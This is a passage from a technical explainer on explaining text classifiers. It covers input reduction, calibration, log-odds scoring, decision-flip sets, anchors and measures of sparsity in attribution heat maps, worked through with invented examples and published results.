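Human accuracy fell sharply except on neutral SNLI examples, perhaps because "neutral" is a natural answer when a hypothesis contains almost no information. Feng and colleagues also asked workers to choose between each reduced text and the same number of words picked at random from the original. Workers preferred the reduced text 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task and class, so the remaining words looked close to random.

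One SQuAD example pairs the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" with a paragraph that names different practice sites for two teams. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first. Without that word a reader cannot tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence in where the answer begins rose from 0.90 to 0.92 when it should have fallen. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is not at fault here, because its low score for "Broncos" correctly reflects how little the model uses the word.

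Scores can also change abruptly from one deletion to the next. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was deleted. A heat map for the full text doesn't show this, since each of its scores measures the effect of deleting one word from that text.

A model's confidence can be oversensitive to individual words and still stay high during input reduction, when almost the whole text is removed. If each deletion changes the probability only slightly, the model can remain confident to the end, while normalisation magnifies those slight changes into a heat map that highlights many words.

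However, the experiment does not show that confidence survives most deletions. Feng and colleagues searched for short texts that kept the original prediction, and such a search will tend to find inputs on which the model happens to be confident. Still, a second network with a different design made the same prediction 81.3% of the time when given 50 reduced SNLI examples per class, so the reduced texts were not entirely peculiar to one model.

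Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence mainly to training, which teaches a model to give high probability to the right answer on normal examples but doesn't teach it to be uncertain about nonsense. Overfitting did not seem to be the explanation, because versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training behaved similarly.

They therefore fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the reduced texts. With (x, y) an ordinary example and its correct label, and x̃ a reduced text, the fine-tuning maximises

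Σ ln p(y | x) + λ Σ H(p(· | x̃)).

H is the entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is highest when all classes have the same probability. The constant λ weights this second term and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

After fine-tuning, the average reduced length rose to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. Accuracy on ordinary examples changed by less than one percentage point. The question about Tesla shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. People did better on the new reduced texts in four of the five table rows. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same length did not produce this improvement, so the choice of reduced texts mattered.

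This fine-tuning brings the classifier's confidence closer to the evidence, but it changes the classifier, so it cannot improve the explanation of a model already in use. It also may not produce sparser heat maps. Feng and colleagues did not count highlighted words, and the reduced texts were longer after fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuned models need more words to keep their predictions.

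### Temperature scaling

A cheaper remedy is to correct the probabilities after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard method, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

The user chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out examples. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Since T is positive, the class with the highest logit stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change.

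Temperature scaling often works well for its intended purpose, which is to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. Delaunay measured the average gap between the two on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on word overlap. For the smallest of five decision models, temperature scaling reduced the gap from 0.213 to 0.042.

Rescaling also failed to improve the heat maps of Wallace and colleagues. They had expected this, because a higher temperature lowers the confidence for both the full text and the shortened texts. Feng and colleagues similarly point out, in discussing reduced texts, that fitting one temperature to a whole set of examples doesn't correct overconfidence on particular inputs.

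With two classes, a short proof shows that temperature cannot change the signed order of the leave-one-out scores. Let Δ be the log-odds of the predicted class for the full text, Δᵢ the log-odds without word i, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The score of word i at temperature T is

g_T(i) = σ(Δ / T) − σ(Δᵢ / T).

The first term is the same for every word, so word i scores higher than word j exactly when σ(Δᵢ / T) < σ(Δⱼ / T). Since σ is increasing and T is positive, this happens exactly when Δᵢ < Δⱼ, so changing T cannot change the ranking of the words. By the same argument, a score is positive exactly when Δᵢ < Δ, so changing T cannot change its sign either.

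The order by absolute size can still change, because equal rises and falls in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. At log-odds of 2.5, deleting a word that contributes +0.8 lowers the probability by 0.079, while deleting "slow", which contributes −0.9, raises it by only 0.044. At a high enough temperature, "slow" has the larger effect.

With three or more classes, the proof fails because the probability depends on the predicted class's lead over each of the others. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the general slope. If a feature changes the logit of class r at rate g_r, the probability of class c changes at the rate

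p_c × (g_c − Σ p_r g_r).

The sum is an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Temperature changes those weights, so it can change which word matters most.

Changing the temperature can change which word scores highest. Suppose a news classifier predicts "sport" with a logit 3 above "politics" and 6 above "science". Deleting "striker" cuts the lead over politics to 1 and leaves the lead over science at 6. Deleting "marathon" cuts both leads to 2. If a word's score is the drop in the probability of "sport" when the word is deleted, "striker" scores 0.221 and "marathon" 0.163 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, "striker" scores 0.182 and "marathon" 0.209, because the higher temperature gives more weight to the science class, and only deleting "marathon" reduces the lead over science.

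For the two-class film review, the order of the words stays the same, but their shares do not:

| Word (invented example) | Share, probability | Share, probability at T = 2 | Share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 53% | 45% | 41% |
| warm | 34% | 32% | 31% |
| slightly | 3% | 5.2% | 6% |
| slow | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| film | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Words above 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the review's probability from 0.924 to 0.777, where the curve is straighter. The two strongest words lose some of their exaggerated share, and "slightly" rises above the threshold. At temperature 0.5, the classifier is more confident and the effect reverses, with "Charming" and "warm" together taking 97% of the total and no other word reaching 2%. Raising the temperature to correct an overconfident classifier would therefore make its heat map more crowded in this example.

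Later work found larger benefits from calibration, though mostly outside text. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) reports that calibrating image classifiers visibly changed the faithfulness and robustness of their explanations, especially for methods that treat the classifier as a black box. This is consistent with the two-class proof, which covers only the order of leave-one-out scores.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that the usual calibration data are wrong for explanations, because an explanation method runs the classifier on altered inputs while temperature scaling normally uses intact ones. In their tests on tables and images, ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest calibration error under alteration in nine of 16 settings. For one image transformer, that error rose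 from 0.262 to 0.306.

Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, sorts altered inputs by the fraction of features changed and fits a separate temperature for each level. This cut the image transformer's largest error to 0.008 and made the explanations more stable under tiny changes to the image. On tabular electricity data, they removed the three features that each explanation ranked highest and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one, so the features ranked highest with ReCalX mattered more for performance.

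They also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but it is too loose to be informative. At a 95% guarantee, the bound on the mean squared difference between the actual and ideal scores is at least 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4. The evidence for ReCalX therefore comes from the experiments.

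ReCalX would change little for two-class leave-one-out. Deleting one word always removes the same fraction of a given text, so all the shortened texts get the same temperature and their order by probability stays the same. With ten equal levels, a 20-word text missing one word even falls in the same level as the intact text. ReCalX could help methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP more because they combine texts with very different numbers of missing words.

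### Log-odds

The most direct fix for saturation is to convert each probability to log-odds before calculating the scores. In Delaunay's triage case, removing the emergency sign then gives a score of 1.7 instead of 0.046. The last column of the table shows the resulting shares for the running example.

Using log-odds and raising the temperature T change the shares in the same direction. As T grows, σ(Δ / T) approaches the straight line 1/2 + Δ / (4T), so the shares approach those of the log-odds. With two classes, applying a temperature to the log-odds doesn't change the shares, because it divides every score by T.

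Converting the probability to log-odds undoes the compression of word effects but does not remove any words from the attribution. "Slightly" and "slow" do lower this classifier's log-odds, and without the compression, four words pass the threshold instead of three. The conversion also cannot change the signed order of leave-one-out scores, whatever the number of classes, because the log-odds always rise with the probability.

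Rescaling the probability can change the order of the words under KernelSHAP, which averages over many partly deleted texts. Delaunay tested a log-odds version that needs no extra runs of the classifier. In one experiment, a decision model was prompted to label a routine patient note "immediate" if it contained any of several code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". With two or three code words present, KernelSHAP ranked them all at the top, whether it used probability or log-odds. Leave-one-out found only 71% of them when there were two and 64% when there were three, because the remaining code words kept the probability high after each deletion. Testing combinations of words solved this problem, and also using log-odds brought no further improvement.

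Log-odds did help to show how the code words worked together. Delaunay scored pairs of words to find out whether either word was enough or both were necessary. When any one of three code words was enough, the standard Shapley measure of interaction recovered the full pattern in 57.1% of cases with probabilities and 89.3% with log-odds. When two words were both necessary, probabilities did better, at 100% compared with 92% for log-odds.

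That last result points to a drawback of the conversion, which is that log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale and so also enlarge accidental changes there. If a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, the smallest possible step, from 0.998 to 0.999, changes the log-odds by 0.69. That is more than the combined contributions of "slightly" and "film". Exact probabilities of 0 or 1 would give infinite log-odds, so Delaunay limits the probability to the range from 0.0001 to 0.9999. Changes in the probability beyond those limits don't affect the score.

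In a test on detected prompt injections (texts that try to override a model's instructions), rescaling the probability to log-odds raised the share of known attack words among KernelSHAP's top-ranked words from 0.087 to 0.228. Plain leave-one-out reached 0.328, even though the probabilities were close to 1. Saturation may therefore distort methods that add up changes from different parts of the curve more than it distorts a simple ranking of words by the effect of deleting each one.

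A similar issue arises when tracing a language model's output back to its training examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the gradient of the usual training loss, −ln p, shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as p nears 1. The gradient of the negative log-odds with respect to the logits does not vanish. This can matter when a method combines tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts with different confidence, because the factor 1 − p then varies across tokens and cannot cancel.

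The raw logit of the predicted class is not a safe substitute for the log-odds. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) explains that adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If deleting a word lowers every logit by the same amount, the predicted class's logit might therefore fall without the class becoming any less likely. Log-odds avoid this problem because a shift common to all the logits cancels out.

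This difference matters for interpreting a result that appears to count against unbounded scales. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a method that adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the actual one. Explaining the raw logit instead of the probability worsened the method's faithfulness score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The experiment did not test log-odds, and summing gradients along a path behaves differently from deleting words. The result is still a reason to test a change of scale on the task at hand, even when there is an algebraic argument for it.

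## How does a change in confidence differ from a change in decision?

Converting probabilities to log-odds changes how large a word's effect looks, but on either scale a word can have a large effect without changing the predicted class. Determining whether the classifier would have decided differently without a word requires comparing the predicted class before and after deleting it.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

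Let R be a set of one or more words in a text x, and let y be the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. The sensitivity of the confidence to R is

g(R) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R),

which for a single word is the leave-one-out score. The sensitivity of the decision is

h(R) = 1 if the classifier predicts a class other than y for x without R, and 0 otherwise.

Every word of "Charming, warm, slightly slow film" changes the confidence, but no single deletion changes the decision. Two deletions can.

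| Words removed (invented example) | Log-odds left | Probability of "positive" | Drop in confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.193 | positive |
| Charming | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.302 | positive |
| Charming, film | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.350 | positive |
| Charming, warm | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.655 | negative |

Removing "charming" and "warm" together lowers the probability by 0.655, which is more than the sum of their separate scores, 0.495. This is because the probability curve is steeper once the first word is gone. Single-word scores are therefore unreliable for predicting the effect of removing several words.

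With two classes, the decision flips when the confidence falls below 0.5, so the drop required depends on the starting confidence. A prediction at 0.55 flips after a drop of slightly more than 0.05, while one at 0.99 flips only after a drop of more than 0.49.

A word's score can also poorly reflect the classifier's confidence in the decision it explains. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) used LIME to explain why a network classified "the desserts were very bland" as negative with a confidence of 0.99. LIME ranked "bland" first but gave it a notably low score, lower than the score for "love" in another classifier's less confident prediction. A reader cannot tell from such a score whether the network would still classify the review as negative without "bland".

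### The margin over the runner-up

With three or more classes, the starting confidence and the size of the drop may not be enough to determine whether the decision changes. The table shows two invented texts, each before and after deleting one word.

| Class probabilities, full text | After the deletion | Drop in confidence | Margin before | Margin after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.03 | changes |
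| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.43 | 4.58 | 0.79 | stays |

A drop of 0.03 flips the first decision, and a drop 14 times as large leaves the second one standing. The difference lies in the margin, the lead of the predicted class over its strongest rival:

m(R) = ln p(y | x without R) − max ln p(k | x without R), with the maximum taken over all classes k other than y.

After a deletion, the decision stays the same as long as the margin is positive. The margin is the logit of the originally predicted class minus that of the highest-scoring other class. With only two classes, it equals the log-odds of the predicted class. With more, the highest-scoring other class after the deletion may differ from the one for the full text.

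A classifier with K classes always chooses a class whose probability is above 1/2 and never chooses one whose probability is below 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2, the decision depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. For a ten-class topic classifier, this range is 0.1 to 0.5.

Scoring words by the fall in the margin also keeps their ranking the same at every temperature, whereas temperature can change the ranking by probability when there are three or more classes. In the invented news example, the margin is 1 without "striker" and 2 without "marathon". A temperature T divides all margins by T, so removing "striker" always lowers the margin more.

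### Searching for a minimal flip set

A minimal flip set is a smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. For the running example it is "Charming" and "warm".

The only sure way to find such a set of words for an arbitrary network is to try each word on its own, then every pair, and so on. A 20-word sentence has 20 single words, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so ruling out all sets of up to three words takes 1,350 runs of the classifier. Ruling out all sets of up to ten words takes more than 600,000 runs.

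A faster way is to rank the words by attribution and delete them from the top until the decision changes. After the ranking, this takes at most one classifier run per word. The number of deleted words is an upper limit on the size of the minimal flip set, because a different choice of words might have flipped the decision with fewer deletions. Input reduction deletes the lowest-ranked words first and stops before the decision changes. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a procedure that searches for the minimal flip set.

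Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used decision flips to test attention weights. A network computes these weights for words or sentences and uses them to average the words or sentences into one summary of the text. People often read the weights as measures of importance. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then measured how far the class probabilities moved, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a distance between two probability distributions), and checked whether the predicted class changed.

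The first test removed one item at a time. The table shows the results for a network whose final attention weights apply to sentences, usually ten or fewer per document.

| Dataset | Classes | Flips without the most-attended sentence | Flips without a random sentence | Neither removal flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 10 | 14.4% | 3.6% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 5 | 10.3% | 5.4% | 87.1% |
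| Yelp | 5 | 10.4% | 3.4% | 87.7% |

Removing the most-attended sentence nearly always changed the classifier's output probabilities more than removing a random sentence did, but removing the most-attended sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of the documents. Serrano and Smith suspect that redundancy explains this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it.

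In the second test, they removed items from the top of a ranking down until the decision flipped. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by gradient times attention. Sixteen of their networks had an encoder, a set of layers that mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours. In ten of these, the gradient ranking gave a smaller flip set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. This is good evidence against attention as a ranking. The test cannot show that the gradient ranking is good, because nobody knows how small the minimal flip sets were.

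Under every ranking, many items had to be removed before the decision changed. In several comparisons, at least half of the texts kept their class until all or nearly all items were gone. Decisions changed after the most removals in networks with recurrent encoders, which can spread a word's information over the whole text, and after far fewer in networks with no encoder. Serrano and Smith removed these mixed internal representations and left the input words in place, so their counts do not apply directly to word deletion.

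Some texts have no flip set. If the classifier assigns the same class to an empty input, its decision may stay the same whichever words are deleted. Serrano and Smith excluded the texts whose class never changed. They also warn that flips are too coarse a signal for tasks with very many possible outputs, such as predicting the next word, where almost any removal might change the top choice.

### Words that are enough on their own

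Removing the words in a minimal flip set changes the classifier's decision. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) instead look for words that are enough for the decision when all the others are missing. They argue that searching for small sets whose removal changes the decision can produce artefacts that are hard to interpret, because the result still depends on the rest of the text.

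They call a set of words a sufficient input subset if the classifier's output f reaches a threshold τ when it sees only those words, and no smaller part of the set reaches τ. They hide the other words by replacing each one's embedding with an average embedding. Their search has three steps:

1. Mask the word whose absence lowers f the least. Repeat with the remaining words until every word is masked.
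2. Starting from the fully masked text, restore the words in reverse order until f reaches τ. The restored words are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other words, until what remains of the text no longer reaches τ.

The first pass over a 20-word sentence takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 runs of the classifier. Finding k subsets in a text of n words takes on the order of n²k runs. The search continues after f first drops below τ because removing more words can make f rise again.

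For the running example with τ = 0.6, the first step masks "slow", "slightly", "film", "warm" and "Charming" in that order. "Charming" alone gives a probability of 0.881, so it is the first subset. The other four words still give 0.622, so the search runs a second round and finds "warm", which gives 0.818 alone. The remaining "slightly slow film" gives 0.269, so the search ends with two subsets of one word each. With τ = 0.8, the search would have ended after "Charming", because "slightly" and "slow" lower the probability for the remaining text to 0.622. It would have missed "warm", even though that word alone exceeds the threshold.

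Carter and colleagues prove that no single word can be dropped from any subset their search returns, but a smaller subset may exist elsewhere in the text. They also prove that masking all the subsets together takes f below τ. If the decision changes at τ, the subsets together form a flip set, as "Charming" and "warm" do here, though it may not be minimal.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicted ratings from beer reviews, treating a predicted aroma score of at least 0.85 as the decision. When LIME, a gradient-based method and single-word masking each chose as many words as a sufficient subset contained, the score predicted from those words was often well below 0.85. When these methods could add words until they reached the threshold, their selections became much longer. Sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the aroma also often failed to preserve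 the decision. A fair part of the sufficient-subset method's advantage comes from the design of the comparison, since its search optimises the same output that the test measures.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, use a weaker condition. The decision must almost always survive random changes to the other words, which is less demanding than surviving their complete absence. The precision of a set of words A is

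prec(A) = the share of randomly altered texts containing A that get the same class as the original,

and A is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. Among the anchors, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a random alteration contains its words. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor for "positive". Unlike a single score for "not", this anchor applies only when both of its words are present.

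The search starts from an empty set and adds the word that gives the highest estimated precision, drawing more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes an extended version that keeps several of the best candidates at each step. The Alan Turing Institute lists the amount of sampling among the method's drawbacks.

The words the software reports also depend on how it alters the text. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the public code and found that by default it replaces each word outside the anchor with an "unknown" symbol with probability 1/2, whereas the paper that introduced the method described replacing words with similar ones. The code also looks for the shortest anchor instead of measuring coverage. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text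 Data* (2022) notes that, under this kind of sampling, the shortest anchor also has the greatest coverage.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that an anchor can omit a necessary word if the text repeats it often enough. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" only when both "not" and "bad" are present, and "bad" occurs five times. At least one "bad" remains in 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97% of the altered texts, so an anchor containing only "not" passes the 0.95 threshold.

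### Strength, near-misses and uniqueness

Explanations based on the decision are short because they omit information that a heat map contains. The minimal flip set of the running example consists of "Charming" and "warm" but doesn't show that "Charming" contributes a third more to the log-odds than "warm". The set also omits "slow", the strongest evidence against the decision, because deleting that word makes the classifier more confident.

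Counting only flips also hides how close a deletion came to changing the decision. Deleting "Charming" and "film" lowers the probability to 0.574, and deleting "film" alone leaves it at 0.909, but both count as no flip. Conversely, a small flip set may reflect a narrow margin more than an important word. In the first three-class text above, almost any disturbance could have changed the decision, including the broken grammar that a deletion leaves.

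There may be more than one minimal set of words whose removal flips the decision. Suppose three words each add 1.0 to the log-odds and a fourth subtracts 1.5. Removing any two of the three flips the decision, so there are three minimal sets. A method that reports only one of them omits a word that matters as much as the two it includes, whereas a heat map would colour all three the same.

Anchors have this problem even in the running example. "Charming" keeps the log-odds at 0.8 or more whichever other words are removed, and "warm" keeps them at 0.3 or more, so each is an anchor with a precision of 1. The version that Lopardo and colleagues analyse picks between two such anchors at random, so a reader might see only "warm" and not learn that "Charming" is the stronger word.

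Reporting the margin left after each deletion would show how strongly each word affects the classifier's output and which deletions nearly change its decision. Showing several flip sets or anchors would help when more than one exists, but it would make the explanation longer.

### Very confident decisions

If high confidence meant that a decision rested on plenty of evidence, users could skip these searches for confident predictions. Brom tested a related idea in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a single-author preprint dated 28 October 2026, using decision models of the kind that Delaunay audited. The experiments used Laya, a family of models with public weights, and Jev, which is available only through an online service. The texts were short requests to a virtual assistant, each with five possible intents.

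For 1,000 requests in each of four configurations of Laya, Brom ranked the words by leave-one-out score and deleted them from the top down. The deletion curve records what remains of the original decision's probability after a share q of the words is gone:

D(q) = min{1, p(y | x without the top share q of words) / p(y | x)}.

The area under this curve lies between 0 and 1. A small area means the probability drops sharply early on, which Brom treats as a sign of a faithful ranking. The last column gives the rank correlation between each decision's confidence and the area under its curve.

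| Language and model | Area, leave-one-out order | Area, random order | Correlation of confidence with area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multilingual, fine-tuned | 0.631 | 0.790 | +0.25 |
| Portuguese, multilingual | 0.490 | 0.675 | −0.38 |
| English, multilingual | 0.514 | 0.693 | −0.13 |
| English, English-only | 0.555 | 0.723 | +0.09 |

On average, the leave-one-out order did better than a random one in all four configurations. But confidence was a poor predictor of which explanations were faithful, since the correlation between confidence and faithfulness never exceeded 0.38 in absolute value. Fine-tuning the multilingual model on Portuguese requests reversed the sign of this correlation, so that more confident decisions tended to have less faithful explanations.

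Brom acknowledges that part of this correlation comes from how the area is calculated. The curve is divided by the starting probability and capped at 1, so the area can vary less with the starting probabilities when nearly all of them are close to 1. Leave-one-out also has an advantage over the random order because the same deletions produce its ranking and test it.

Two Portuguese requests show that deleting a single word can change some confident decisions but not others. The fine-tuned model classified a question about the time difference between California and New York as a time conversion, with a probability of 0.997. The word "horária" ("time", as an adjective) accounted for 0.995 of that probability, and deleting the word changed the decision. The model classified a request for notifications about calendar events as setting a calendar entry, with a probability of 0.9999, and no single-word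 deletion changed that decision.

Brom describes the second case as redundant evidence. However, its area was 0.998, so the probability can barely have fallen anywhere on the curve, even at the end, where, by the formula, every word has been deleted. The model may have favoured the calendar option before reading any of the request. This is plausible because, in Brom's results, deleting every word left the fine-tuned model's decision unchanged in 41.9% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In those cases, the list of options partly explains the decision.

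To study combinations of words, Brom divided each request into at most eight units, each a word or phrase, and ran the model on every subset, which takes at most 256 runs. The same runs could also identify an exact minimal flip set of these units. A formula with one term per unit and one per pair explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation in log-odds across the subsets, so larger combinations added little for requests this short.

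Brom then ranked the units by their exact Shapley values and compared each ranking with all possible orders of deletion for the same request. More confident decisions had slightly more faithful rankings in all four Laya configurations tested, but an increase of 10 in log-odds raised a ranking by only 4 to 10 percentile points. Leave-one-out did worse than the Shapley ranking in every comparison. Brom concludes that users have to measure faithfulness for each decision separately.

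The runner-up depends on the options the user supplies. When Brom replaced the three options other than the decision and its runner-up, one of those two changed in about 75% of requests. An explanation of why one option beat another therefore applies only to the list of options it was computed for.

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers give one option exactly 1.00. If the probability is 1.00 both with and without a word, nobody can tell how much the word contributed. Brom could identify the most important unit with certainty in only 17% to 21% of Jev's decisions. A test for decision flips avoids this problem because it needs only Jev's decisions.

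Confidence also did little to predict how easily a spelling mistake could change a decision. Brom searched each of 200 Portuguese requests for the typo that most lowered the probability of the original decision. One typo changed the fine-tuned model's decision in 27.5% of the requests, and up to three typos changed it in 77.5%. The median confidence of the changed decisions had been 0.9999 before the typos. In an English example, "open temperature" was classified as a weather query with a probability of 0.9993, while "open temprature" was classified as a request to play music with a probability of only 0.33, the highest of five options.

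A typo replaces a word with an unfamiliar string, so it tests something different from a deletion. Brom also did not run this search on Jev, and the search looked for the most damaging typo each time. When Brom put random typos into 10% of the words, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on Portuguese requests fell only from 97.3% to 94.4%.

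## How is sparsity measured across a test set?

A heat map with two coloured words is visibly sparser than one with ten. To compare attribution methods over a thousand texts, researchers need a sparsity score for each text and a rule for combining the scores.

Most measures start from the normalised importances, or shares. If word i has score gᵢ, its share is

sᵢ = |gᵢ| / (|g₁| + … + |g_n|).

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) calls this share the fractional contribution. The shares in a text are never negative and add up to 1, so formulas for probability distributions apply to them.

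### Measures for a single text

- The threshold count is the number of words with a share of at least t. In the SST experiment, t was 0.05.
- The top-share count is the smallest number of words that together hold a fixed part of the weight, such as 80%.
- The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is G = 1 − 2 Σ s₍ₖ₎ (n − k + ½) / n, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest. A higher value means a sparser explanation.
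- The entropy is H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which Bhatt and colleagues use as their measure of complexity. It runs from 0, when one word holds all the weight, to ln n, when all n words hold the same.
- The effective number of words is exp(H). It equals k when k words have equal shares and the rest have none, so it is easier to read than the entropy.
- The size of the minimal flip set depends on the classifier's decisions and not on the shares.

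The table applies these measures to the leave-one-out scores of "Charming, warm, slightly slow film", with two extreme cases for comparison.

| Measure (invented example) | Probability scores | Log-odds scores | Five equal scores | One nonzero score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a share of at least 0.05 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Words holding 80% of the weight | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.80 |
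| Entropy | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Effective number of words | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Size of the minimal flip set | 2 | 2 | depends on the classifier | depends on the classifier |

The probability scores look sparser on every measure based on shares, because the probability curve exaggerates the strongest words here. The minimal flip set has two words on either scale, since rescaling the output doesn't change any decision.

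The flip set can also change greatly when the shares barely change. If the classifier added 5 to the log-odds of every text, the effective number for the probability scores would fall from 3.0 to 2.7, making the explanation slightly sparser. But deleting words could no longer flip the decision, because removing all three supporting words would still leave log-odds of 3.8. The shares describe how an explanation divides its weight, so a reader cannot infer from them how many words the decision needs.

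A related measure, effective complexity, also requires running the classifier. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes it as the smallest number of important features needed to keep the expected loss within a chosen tolerance. The same review calls entropy convenient to compute but warns that it may not match what people mean by complexity.

Small changes to the formulas also change the results. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies the internal features of language models and not word attributions, measures the share of positive weight held by the top k tokens. For the probability scores in the running example, the top two words hold 97% of the positive weight but 86% of the absolute weight, because the positive measure ignores "slow" and "slightly". The same paper calculates entropy after putting the scores through a softmax. That would be a poor choice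 for leave-one-out scores because they lie between −1 and 1, and a softmax at the default temperature of 1 makes the five words' shares nearly equal. The effective number of words becomes 4.95 out of a possible 5.

### What a sparsity measure should do

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures from signal processing against six criteria. Each criterion states how a particular change to a list of scores, taken as absolute values, should affect sparsity. The last two columns of the table show whether Bhatt and colleagues' entropy and the Gini index meet each criterion.

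| Criterion | Change to the scores | Required effect on sparsity | Entropy of shares | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some weight from a stronger word to a weaker one | Falls | yes | yes |
| Scaling | Multiply every score by the same number | None | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every score | Falls | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Repeat the whole list of scores | None | no | yes |
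| Bill Gates | Keep raising one word's score | Rises | yes | yes |
| Babies | Add words that score zero | Rises | no | yes |

Only the Gini index met all six criteria in the comparison. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that the 2009 version of the work found a second measure that meets them all, the pq-mean. The entropy column follows from the formula above. In Hurley and Rickard's table, entropy meets none of the criteria, but their version squares the scores first and, as printed, increases when the weight spreads out.

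A threshold count met only the Babies criterion. Dividing the scores by their total first, as Wallace and colleagues did, makes it meet Scaling too, but not Robin Hood. If "Charming" and "warm" had shares of 44% and 43% instead of 53% and 34%, the count would still be three. Hurley and Rickard also object that the count depends crucially on the threshold. They consider a plain count of nonzero scores useless for noisy data. For a softmax classifier, that count would be close to the length of the text.

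The Gini index meets all six criteria, but that does not make it the best choice for heat maps. If a ten-word review had each of the running example's five scores twice, a reader would have twice as many important words to take in. The effective number would double from 3.0 to 6.1, but the Gini index would still be 0.52. Hurley and Rickard themselves call Cloning, which requires the index to stay the same in this case, arguable for some applications.

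Because the Gini index meets the Babies criterion, adding words that score zero raises it even though the explanation of the original words hasn't changed. Adding five such words to the running example raises the index from 0.52 to 0.76 and leaves the effective number at 3.0. The Gini index therefore suits questions about how selective a method is relative to text length, and the effective number suits questions about how much a person has to read.

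The maximum of the Gini index depends on the length of the text. With Hurley and Rickard's formula, a vector of n scores with only one nonzero entry has an index of 1 − 1/n, so a five-word text cannot score above 0.80. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), which applies the index to clinical language models, gives this value as 1. The difference is negligible for a vector with hundreds of entries.

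### The threshold of 0.05

A threshold of 0.05 is lax for short texts and strict for long ones. If attribution were spread evenly over a text's n words, each word would get a share of 1/n. The threshold equals that share only in a 20-word text. It is a quarter of the even share in a five-word text and three times the even share in a 60-word text.

With random normal scores, roughly 70% of words pass in a 10-word text, 42% in a 20-word text and 11% in a 40-word text. A test set of long reviews would therefore look much sparser than one of short reviews, even if the attribution method were useless on both.

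The threshold count can be zero, which implies perfect sparsity, even when the weight is spread evenly. If a text has 100 words with equal shares, each share is 0.01 and none passes a threshold of 0.05. Something similar happens when a model reads characters instead of words. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors for Interpretable NLP*, a web supplement to the SST experiment by Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, describes a character-level BiLSTM on SST. Importance was often spread roughly uniformly over the characters because no single character had much influence, although question marks stood out as strongly negative. A sentence of 20 words has around 100 characters, so in many of these sentences almost no characters would pass the 0.05 threshold. Counts are therefore comparable only between models that divide the text into the same units.

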